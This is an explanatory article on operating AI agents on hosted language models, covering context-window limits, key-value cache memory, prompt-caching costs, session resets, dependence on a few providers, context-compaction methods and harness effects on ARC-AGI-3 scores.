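# Running AI agents on hosted models: session resets, dependence on providers, and operator control

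## What a hosted agent is made of and what a new session loses

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives a task, calls a tool such as a file editor or web browser, reads the result and decides what to do next. It continues until it writes a final answer. Most agents run on a hosted model, which means that a company called the provider keeps the model on its servers and sells access to it. The operator, usually a different person or organisation, sets up the agent, runs it and is responsible for what it does.

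Use of such agents has grown quickly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to more than four hundred models. Requests in which the model calls an external tool grew from almost none of that traffic in 2024 to roughly half by April 2026. OpenRouter carries about 2 percent of the world's model use, and its customers are probably more technical than most, so the share elsewhere may well differ.

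A hosted agent's model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software has to cut, summarise or clear earlier text. The agent also depends on machines, contracts and accounts that belong to other companies.

### A bug fix in three calls

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call. This limit covers both input and output, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of OpenAI's coding agent.

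Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a function, `mean()`, in a file named stats.py. The function adds up a list of numbers and divides by how many there are, so an empty list makes it divide by zero and crash. The user wants it to return 0 instead. The agent has a model, a harness and a sandbox. The harness is the software that assembles the model's context, carries out its tool calls and stores its records. The sandbox is a separate computing environment where the agent runs code and edits files.

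The table below lists every piece of text in the job and the calls that contain it. The token counts are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Text | Comes from | Tokens | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a coding agent. You may run commands in the project folder", plus descriptions of the tools | Harness | 3,000 | sent | sent | sent |
| "`mean()` in stats.py crashes on an empty list. Make it return 0." | User | 20 | sent | sent | sent |
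| Private reasoning, then a command to print stats.py | Model | 80 | produced | sent | sent |
| The contents of stats.py | Sandbox | 400 | | sent | sent |
| Private reasoning, then a command that adds `if not values: return 0` and runs the tests | Model | 150 | | produced | sent |
| "12 passed" | Sandbox | 50 | | | sent |
| "`mean()` now returns 0 for an empty list. All tests pass." | Model | 30 | | | produced |
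| **Total input** | | | **3,020** | **3,500** | **3,700** |

After each of the first two tool calls, the harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the command and its output to the end of the text, and sends the full text back to the model. The third reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends. Codex works the same way. Each request that Bolin prints begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

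The first call does not change the model. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output, hold no trace of the user's request. The second call deals with the right bug because its text includes the request. If the harness had sent only the contents of stats.py, the input would have contained code but no task. Engineers describe these calls as stateless, and an agent "remembers" earlier steps only in the sense that something includes them in the model's input again.

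The provider can store the conversation history instead of the harness. *Building Custom Harnesses with the Codex Responses API* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes an option in OpenAI's interface that lets the harness send just the new message and an identifier for the previous response. OpenAI's server then rebuilds the full history from its own storage, and the earlier text still goes into the prompt. A customer whose policy forbids the provider to retain data may be unable to use this option. Bolin writes that Codex did not use it as of January 2026, mainly to keep every request complete in itself and to support such customers.

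Codex receives the model's private reasoning from OpenAI as an encrypted block with a short readable summary. It stores the block and returns it with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it. The operator therefore holds a copy of the reasoning that only the provider can read.

Because the harness resends everything at each step, the three calls above send 10,220 tokens to produce a conversation of 3,730, and the total sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the repeated processing with prompt caching, which reuses the computation for the start of a request when it exactly matches the start of an earlier one. The cache is not memory, because the harness must still send the earlier text again for the model to use it.

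### What clearing the context removes

Suppose the harness clears the context after the second call, when the edit is in place and the tests have passed but the model has not yet reported back. In a reset like this, a new session starts with only what was stored outside the old context. The harness still has its 3,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions on disk and sends them as usual.

A new session loses the conversation, including the request and the user's choice of 0 over, say, an error message. It also loses the test result and the private reasoning, in which the model may have considered another fix and found that it broke something. If the model meant to check `median()` for the same fault but didn't write that down anywhere, that intention is lost too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep records between tasks, includes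 among the losses which tool outputs the agent trusted and which sub-goals it abandoned. Without a record of the abandoned sub-goals, a new session can waste time trying them again.

Much survives the start of a new session. The weights are unchanged, so the new session is as competent at Python as the old one. The edited stats.py is still in the sandbox. Records in outside systems remain, such as a ticket in a bug tracker or a log of commands that the harness wrote to disk. Credentials still work. The effects of the agent's actions also remain, whether it changed one line of code or sent a customer an invoice.

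Problems arise when an agent's actions have lasting effects but the explanation for them is lost. In a new session, the agent may have a working payment credential but no knowledge of a payment made ten minutes earlier. For this reason, Ding and colleagues count permissions, credentials and outside commitments as part of an agent's persistent state, along with the notes people normally think of as its memory. They point out that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

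Clearing the context leaves files in the sandbox intact, but restarting or replacing the machine underneath may delete them. Many agents run in containers, packaged environments that hosting software routinely stops and replaces, and a replaced container loses any file that was not stored outside it. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined the code and deployment files of 433 open-source agent systems. Of the 265 that needed to keep conversations, paused runs or memories between requests, 99 (37.4 percent) would lose them when the process restarted and 110 (41.5 percent) when the container was replaced. When the researchers triggered restarts, forced shutdowns and similar events on 12 of the systems, 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred. All the systems use the LangGraph framework and come from public repositories, so the percentages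 may not carry over to commercial products.

LangGraph's documentation warns that a resumed run may repeat steps it had already completed, so an agent could send the same email or charge the same card twice. Mastouri and colleagues also found 87 systems that both act on the outside world and resume or retry their work, though they could not tell from the files alone how many would do damage by repeating a step. Another 22 systems create sandboxes or other resources that cost money while they run. In 14 of those, only the shutdown code releases the resources, and that code does not run if the process is killed.

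### The layers an agent depends on

Each of the three calls in the example passed through other layers besides the model and the harness. The next table lists the layers, who usually controls each one, and the signs an operator would see if it failed.

| Layer | Part in the bug fix | Who usually controls it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the next command or answer | The provider | An error because the provider has withdrawn the model, or different behaviour on the same prompt after an update |
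| Inference compute | Runs the model on specialised chips | The provider, or a company that rents chips to it | Slow replies, time-outs, requests turned away for lack of capacity |
| Cloud | Houses the provider's servers and often the operator's harness and sandbox | A cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google | Several services go down together, or a replaced container comes back empty |
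| Network | Carries requests and replies | Internet carriers, and the operator at its own end | A dropped connection that leaves it unclear whether a request went through |
| Harness | Builds the prompt, runs commands, keeps the history | The operator, or the vendor of a finished agent product | A crash in mid-run, or a prompt with something missing from it |
| Tools | Print the file, edit it, run the tests | The operator for local tools, outside companies for the rest | Error messages, output in an unexpected format, or an action that succeeds without a confirmation |
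| Accounts | Authorise and pay for every call | The provider or tool owner grants access, the operator holds the keys | Correct requests refused because a key has expired, a spending limit has run out or an account is suspended |

Products divide these layers differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents from public information as of 31 December 2025. OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, controls the harness of its Breeze agents but runs them only on OpenAI models, which the product selects automatically. A business that builds an agent in Breeze is its operator in the ordinary sense but has no say over the model (the top row of the table).

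Tools from outside companies are the weak spot for everyone, even firms that own their models. For example, Codex restricts what its own command tool can access, but Bolin notes that this restriction does not cover tools a user connects from elsewhere, which must enforce their own limits.

Layers can also share an owner or a supplier without the operator noticing. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents. These relationships include OpenAI offering its models through Google Cloud and ByteDance accessing OpenAI's models under a Microsoft licence. An operator who buys the same model from two resellers still depends on a single model.

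### How few models most agents rely on

Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The exceptions are mainly Chinese, since Chinese developers tend to use their own models. Only nine of the 30 explicitly let users choose among providers. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the research, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer warned that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety in one model could affect hundreds of agents. The sample favours well-known products and large companies, and the counts are not weighted by usage.

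Large companies' spending on language models is about as concentrated. Three AI companies receive roughly 88 to 89 percent of it, according to surveys compiled in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). Some of the survey data comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

A count by tokens gives a very different picture. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, took the shares of model suppliers on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026 and found that the largest had 19 percent and no other reached 16. He summarises concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all market shares and scales the sum so that a monopoly scores 10,000:

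$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of supplier $i$, written as a fraction. Model use on OpenRouter scores 1,149, about the same as a market of eight or nine equal suppliers, and well under the 1,800 at which United States authorities call a market highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, and three companies together hold 63 percent of that market.

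The figures can all be right. Tokens from cheap models count as much as tokens from expensive ones, and Akimitsu attributes about 66 percent of OpenRouter activity in July 2026 to Chinese models with downloadable weights. People who sign up with a routing service are also the most likely to want several suppliers. Dependence on three companies therefore better describes finished agent products and corporate budgets, while developers who assemble their own agents have a wider choice and many of them use it.

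In January 2026, 81 percent of the large companies surveyed in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* were using or testing three or more model families, and 70 percent of the OpenRouter accounts that Borri and colleagues studied used at least two providers. These figures don't show how exposed a particular agent is to the failure of one provider. A company can have one model answering customers and another writing code, without having tested either agent on the other's model. If one provider fails, the agent built on its model still stops.

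### Losing information and losing the ability to act

Resets and provider failures both interrupt work, and they can look alike from the outside. In the bug-fix example, if the harness clears the context after the second call, the provider still responds immediately and the model can edit files as well as before. But the model no longer has the request to fix the bug, so it will sit idle or start on the wrong task until someone supplies the request again.

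If the provider stops answering at that same moment, the operator's machine still holds all 3,700 tokens of the third request, including the test result, but the agent can't continue. Once service returns, the harness sends the same text and the agent finishes the job.

Session resets and provider outages need mostly different remedies. Good notes let an agent recover from a reset, but they don't help during an outage because no model is available to read them. A second provider keeps the agent working through an outage but cannot restore a plan that nobody wrote down. Mastouri and colleagues listed 14 guarantees that a containerised agent needs from its deployment, and only four concern saved state. Most of the others deal with running work. An agent can save every step and still leave a job unfinished because nothing restarts it.

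Some set-ups tie the two problems together. An operator who leaves the conversation history on the provider's servers loses access to it while those servers are down. Encrypted reasoning also ties the problems together, even when the operator stores everything locally. An operator who moves a half-finished job from OpenAI to another company can take the commands, files and test results, but the new model must work without the reasoning behind them.

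## Working out how much a session can hold

A long job fits in one session if its text stays within the model's context window and the model still works well on that much text. It may still cost more than the operator can afford, because the harness resends the history at every call.

### Why context windows are finite

Hosted models are transformers, a design in which each token draws on the tokens before it through an operation called attention. In every layer of the model, each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model multiplies its query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

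$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. Tokens whose keys match the query closely get large weights, and most of the rest contribute almost nothing.

A text of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ of these comparisons in every attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run side by side) of every layer. That is about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens, so making the text 100 times as long multiplies the comparisons by 10,000.

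Memory is the other constraint. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new text follows them, so the server stores them instead of computing them again for each new token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and its size is easy to work out:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

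The factor of 2 accounts for the key and value stored for each token. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, it needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token, so a million-token session would need about 328 GB. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work, has 80 GB of memory, so the cache alone would fill more than four of them. The model's weights take another 140 GB. The server must also read the whole cache for each token it produces, so replies slow down as the context grows.

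Newer designs reduce each term of the formula. In the example, 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads, which makes the cache one-eighth the size it would be if each query head had its own. Storing each number in 1 byte instead of 2 halves the million-token cache to 164 GB. Some models let most layers attend only to recent text. If 16 of the 80 layers kept every token and the other 64 kept only the latest 4,096, the million-token cache would shrink to about 67 GB, even at 2 bytes per number. Other designs store a compressed version of the keys and values, or replace attention in some layers with a running state of fixed size.

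Serving software can also waste less of the memory. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, compares one method, PagedAttention, to an operating system's virtual memory. PagedAttention stores the cache in small blocks that don't have to be next to each other, so the server doesn't need to reserve space for text that may never arrive.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer and head counts of their current models, so an operator can't do this calculation for them and has to start from the context window the provider advertises.

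### Current windows and prices

Context windows now usually hold about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for all four of the company's current models. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for the model of that name, released in September 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, has 1,048,576, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The table also gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Those for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of 1 December 2026.

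| Model | Context window | Longest reply | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 128,000 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 million | 128,000 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 million | 128,000 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 128,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompts up to 272,000 tokens | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | $10 | $1 | $50 |
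| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default | $3 | $0.15 | $15 |

Prices change faster than context windows. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output on prompts under 272,000 tokens, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon, its model for long projects, at $2 for input and scheduled a rise to $4 for 1 December, as EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) reported. A budget made in November could therefore be out by a factor of two in December.

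Some models also charge more for long prompts. If a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra doubles the input and cache rates and raises the output rate by half for the entire request. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, even if most of that prompt comes from the cache. The other current Claude models charge the same rate at any length.

The input and the reply must both fit in the window. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens, which is the window minus the longest possible reply. Reserving the same number of tokens for the reply on Claude Opus 5.5 leaves 872,000 for input. Instructions and tool descriptions also count as input. Anthropic counts 325 tokens for its command-line tool and about 6,600 for its set of browser tools.

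The remaining 872,000 tokens hold less than the figure of a million suggests. Anthropic estimates that a typical web page takes 2,500 tokens, a large page of documentation 25,000 and a research paper in PDF form 125,000, so only six such papers fit. Providers also split text into tokens differently. Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, with Claude Opus 4.7, and the new one can produce up to 35 percent more tokens from the same text. In the worst case, a million new tokens hold only as much text as about 740,000 old ones. The safe course is to measure a sample of the agent's real text with the provider's own token counter.

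With those numbers an operator can estimate how many calls fit into a session:

$$\text{calls} = \frac{\text{window} - \text{room for the reply} - \text{fixed instructions}}{\text{tokens added per call}}$$

If an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 starts with 12,000 tokens of instructions and tools, and each call adds 3,000 tokens, it can make 286 calls before it runs out of room.

### The cost of 200 calls

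Now suppose that a job takes 200 calls and each adds 3,000 tokens of commands, tool output and replies. Leaving the fixed instructions aside, the context ends at 600,000 tokens, which fits in every window in the table. But the first call processes 3,000 input tokens, the second 6,000, the third 9,000, and so on up to 600,000. The total is

$$3{,}000 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 60.3 \text{ million input tokens}$$

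The earlier text enters a session, the more tokens it adds to the total, because every later call resends it. A 25,000-token page that the agent opens at call 10 is sent again in each of the 190 calls that follow, adding 4.75 million tokens.

The harness can shorten the context through compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. Suppose it does this whenever the context reaches 150,000 tokens, and each summary takes 10,000. The first compaction comes after call 50 and another follows every 47 calls, for four in all. The total falls to 15.6 million input tokens, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries.

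Prompt caching changes the price of those tokens but not their number. The provider keeps the key-value cache between calls and charges less for the part of a prompt it can read from that cache. On Claude Opus 5.5, writing to the cache costs $5 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input, and reading from it costs $0.20 per million. Over the whole job, the harness writes 600,000 tokens to the cache ($3.00) and reads 59.7 million from it ($11.94).

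| Method | Input tokens | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | 60.3 million | $241 | $1,083 |
| Full history with caching | 60.3 million | $15 | $119 |
| Compaction, no caching | 15.6 million | $62 | $156 |
| Compaction with caching | 15.6 million | $6 | $23 |

These figures exclude the cost of the replies. If 500 of the 3,000 tokens in each call are the model's output, the replies add $2 on Claude Opus 5.5 with any of the four methods. On GPT-6 Astra, they add $5 with compaction and about $6.40 with the full history, because long prompts raise the price per output token.

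On both models, caching saves more than compaction. With caching on, compaction saves only about $9 on Claude Opus 5.5, before subtracting the cost of the four summaries, which is roughly $0.90, mostly for 40,000 tokens of output. An operator of that model has little financial reason to compact a job of this size. The remaining reasons are speed, the context window's limit and the quality of the work.

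Compaction saves $96 on GPT-6 Astra, mainly because the full history passes 272,000 tokens at call 91 and every later call costs double, while the compacted job never reaches that length. With caching, the compacted job would cost about $12 at GPT-6.2 Astra's lower prices. On Claude Haiku 5.5 the price rises at 100,000 tokens, so an operator would want to compact just below that instead of at 150,000.

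Long contexts can also hit the provider's rate limits. The lowest tier for GPT-6 Astra allows a million tokens a minute. If cached tokens count toward the limit, that allows one call a minute near the end of the uncompacted job.

### When the cache expires

Providers keep a cached prompt only for a while because it takes up memory that other customers could use. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and each use renews it. If the agent waits ten minutes for a test suite to finish or for a person to approve a step, the cache expires.

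The agent loses no information when this happens, but the server has to process the full text again, so the next reply starts later and costs more. At the end of the 200-call job on Claude Opus 5.5, the input for one call costs about $0.13 with a working cache and $3.00 after a lapse. If every step took longer than five minutes, the provider would bill all 60.3 million tokens at the cache-writing price, for a total of about $302, compared with $241 without caching.

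Anthropic also sells a cache that lasts an hour, but writing to it costs twice the ordinary input price. Using it would add $1.80 to the job. A single lapse of the five-minute cache costs more than that once the context is longer than about 375,000 tokens, so the hour-long cache is worth having for an agent that often waits for people or slow programs. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, includes 30-minute and 12-hour caches for GPT-6.2. The listed prices for writing to them are 1.25 and 2.5 times the input price, respectively. The 12-hour cache could keep a session's context available overnight, until someone arrives to approve the next step.

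A cache can also fail when there is no delay between calls, because the new prompt must begin exactly as the stored one did. In the deeper layers of the model, the key and value of each token depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one early token makes every stored entry after it wrong. If a harness puts the current time at the top of its instructions, the operator pays to process the whole prompt again at each call. Putting the time at the end avoids this. Compaction also rewrites early text, so the next call has to store the new summary, but at 10,000 tokens this costs only a few cents.

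Providers report in each response how many input tokens came from the cache. An operator who expects nearly all of them to be cached but finds far fewer should look for a slow step or for text that changes near the start of the input.

### Advertised and usable length

The advertised window is the amount of text that the provider's server will accept. It doesn't measure how well the model uses that much text, and for years tests of this were discouraging. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last and worse when it was in between, a pattern the researchers called "lost in the middle". In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models on simple tasks and found that they became less reliable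 as the input grew, which it called "context rot". Both sets of models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The newest results are much better. OpenAI uses a test called MRCR, which places several near-identical requests in a long artificial conversation, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal. The model must then reproduce the reply to one of them, say the third. The score measures how closely its output matches that reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives these results for the version with eight requests, or "needles":

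| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The older model lost almost 18 points between the two lengths, and its successor lost fewer than 4. The blogger and programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on launch day that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a persistent problem with long contexts, though he had not yet tried the model. OpenAI ran the test itself and published no figures for Claude or Gemini. It reported the best score from any reasoning setting, so an agent running at a cheaper setting may do worse.

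Google's figure comes from a different test, GraphWalks. A long list of connections between points fills the prompt, and the model has to find, for example, which points lie a certain number of steps from a given start. This requires combining many entries, so the task is closer to reasoning than to search. Google announced that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2 percent on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

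These scores make it unlikely that the best current models simply overlook text in the middle of a long prompt. They are weaker evidence about how well an agent uses earlier text at its 180th call. In MRCR, the final question specifies what to find, whereas an agent may have to notice unprompted that an error message from call 12 rules out the command it is about to run.

The correct answer in such a test also stays correct throughout, whereas an agent's context fills up with outdated text. If the agent read a settings file at call 10 and changed it at call 90, both versions are in the context at call 180, and a model with perfect recall could still act on the old one. Much of the other text is the model's own work, including abandoned plans and wrong guesses.

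Small error rates also add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes 200 steps without error in only 37 percent of runs. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic.

OpenAI's own results suggest that recall and agent work improve at different rates. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the eight-needle score at the longest lengths rose by 22.5 points, while the score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, rose by 5.7 points to 59.3 percent. The comparison is rough, since those tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to length. Anthropic claims that its Fable 5 model stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks, which is closer to an operator's concern. Work of that length exceeds a one-million-token window, so the claim must cover sessions that shorten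 their context or keep notes outside it. Operators can therefore learn little from it about how full to let a single window get.

The operator can measure that directly. Saved records of past jobs contain many points where the right next step is known. The operator can replay those steps several times each, preceded by 50,000, 150,000, 300,000 and 600,000 tokens of real history, and count how often the agent gets them right. If the success rate drops between 300,000 and 600,000 tokens, the usable length for that agent lies between those two lengths, regardless of the advertised window, and the harness should shorten the context before it reaches that length.

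## Choosing what to keep when the context window fills

Once an operator has decided how long the context may get, the harness needs a way to shorten it. It can drop the oldest messages, clear old tool results, or replace the history with a summary. It can also start a new session from a handoff, which is stored material describing what the old session did and what comes next. A separate setting determines whether the model's private reasoning stays in the context between calls.

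Most products combine these methods. *CTXAgent* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, trims old tool results and moves large ones out of the context, then summarises the history as it nears the window's limit. Codex summarises on OpenAI's servers and keeps the user's latest messages. By default, both start summarising at a fixed token count and follow a fixed procedure.

### What each method removes

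Suppose an agent is moving a shop's website to a new payment library. At the start, the user told it to leave the invoice database alone. At call 10 the agent opened the library's manual, and at call 40 it worked out in its private reasoning that one approach would charge some customers twice. At call 150 it has just run the tests, and its context window is full.

| Text in the context | Drop the oldest messages | Clear old tool results | Summarise | Reset with a handoff |
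|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave the invoice database alone" (call 1) | Gone, unless the harness always keeps the first message | Kept | Kept if the summary repeats it | Kept if the handoff repeats it or the harness resends the request |
| The library's manual (call 10) | Gone | Gone, but a note of which page the agent opened remains | Reduced to a few facts | Gone, unless the handoff names it |
| Reasoning about the double charge (call 40) | Gone | Kept if the harness retains reasoning | Kept if the summary mentions it | Kept if the handoff mentions it |
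| Latest test results (call 150) | Kept | Kept | Usually in the summary | Usually in the handoff |

Truncation, which drops the oldest messages, needs no extra model call. It suits work in which only the recent past matters, such as answering unrelated support tickets one after another. *PRO-LONG* (2026), a paper on agents that search a log of their own past, mentions game-playing agents that receive only their last 16 observations. Truncation is risky in longer projects because the oldest message usually contains the task.

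Dropping a message at every call can also be expensive, because it changes the start of the prompt, so the cached prompt can't be reused. At 150,000 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, the input for each call then costs about $0.75 instead of $0.04. If each call adds 3,000 tokens, dropping 50,000 tokens at a time would limit the extra cost to about one call in 17.

Clearing tool results removes the bulkiest text and leaves the conversation unchanged. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested a version that keeps the latest exchange and the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output. It replaces older output with a short placeholder but keeps the tool's name and the agent's request, so the agent can still see which file it read. It runs only when it would free at least 20,000 tokens.

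If 2,400 of the 3,000 tokens in each call are tool output, this method shrinks the context of a 200-call job from 600,000 tokens to about 160,000. It suits agents that read many files or web pages, since they can usually open them again. It is a poor choice for output the agent can't get again, such as a reply from a service whose data has since changed. Anthropic has reported that clearing tool results improved its score on an internal search test by 29 percent, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites results showing that it works about as well as summarising.

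Summarising shortens everything, including the agent's own messages. The harness asks the model to summarise its work so far, then puts the summary into a fresh context with the usual instructions. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. A summary can also introduce mistakes. If it records that all payment tests passed when the agent had skipped one, nothing in the new context reveals the error, a problem *Beyond Compaction* (2026) raises. Summaries work best when the agent has to maintain its line of reasoning over a long job and the details are saved in files.

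Keeping selected passages of the original text avoids such rewriting. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that picks passages by matching words and following links between steps. On a test of conversations, the method beat Codex-style summaries by 10 percentage points with one open-weight model and 31 with another. But the full conversations averaged only about 1,100 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about sessions hundreds of times longer.

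A full reset discards the old context, so the next session has only the handoff to work from. This suits work with natural breaks, such as building a program one feature at a time. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a harness for computer simulations that resets the context at fixed points in the workflow and keeps records in outside storage. The paper also warns that a handoff is a point of failure, since the next session can't go back to the old context to clarify it.

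Whichever method the harness uses, it must also either keep or discard the model's private reasoning. Discarding it after each call saves tokens, and an agent that sorts independent documents may lose nothing. But the agent in the payment example would lose its reason for rejecting an approach. Keeping the reasoning therefore suits work in which later steps build on earlier discoveries, although the operator often can't read the retained text.

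### Retained reasoning and compaction on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. An agent gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules by making moves, and later levels require what it learned on earlier ones. The score compares the number of moves it uses with a human baseline.

Until September 2026, ARC Prize published official results from a deliberately simple harness. OpenAI's engineers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

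OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a harness that retained the model's reasoning and summarised the history instead of truncating it. OpenAI reports that with this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

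According to OpenAI, retained reasoning shortened the model's thinking before each move and made its strategies more coherent, and compaction preserved what it had learned over longer runs. But OpenAI published a score only for both changes together, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 25 points came from each. The limit also changed from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. OpenAI considers the two limits nearly equal because most of the text is game grids, which take about one token per character.

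OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish the result, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just taken the record with 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* pointed out that Opus 5 set that record in the official harness, without the two settings, so the scores don't show which model is better.

In September ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself with GPT-6 Astra. It used its Semi-Private games, which it does not publish. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction for long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort. Costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

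| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

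At maximum effort, the score rose by 36 points while the cost fell by a third. The larger increase, from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, compares maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other. ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance.

These results, like OpenAI's, compare bundles of settings, and ARC Prize doesn't break down the effect of each one. In the bottom row, labeled "none", the gap was still 61.5 points. If "none" turns private reasoning off, as the name suggests, the model had little or no reasoning to retain, so most of the gap would have to come from how the harness kept the rest of the conversation. A test with only one of the settings switched on would be more convincing.

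Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even higher score with a very different method. Strands is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its harness saves every board position in a log file and creates a new agent each time it needs more moves. The new agent searches the log with ordinary file tools, writes short programs to test its ideas, and saves its next moves. Claude Opus 5 reportedly solved every level with this harness.

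The Strands team compares its 99.95 percent with Opus 5's official 30.16 percent. The team doesn't say which games it used, but it mentions 25, which matches the public set. ARC Prize measured the official score on the Semi-Private games, without letting the model run code. The two results therefore differ in games and tools as well as memory. ARC Prize also verifies scores that developers obtain themselves only if it selects them for a check.

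Harnesses tuned to known games can fail badly on others. In an earlier test reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. The Strands result may still hold on unpublished games, because the Strands tools are more general and ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the Semi-Private ones, but it is a vendor's claim that no one has yet repeated on them.

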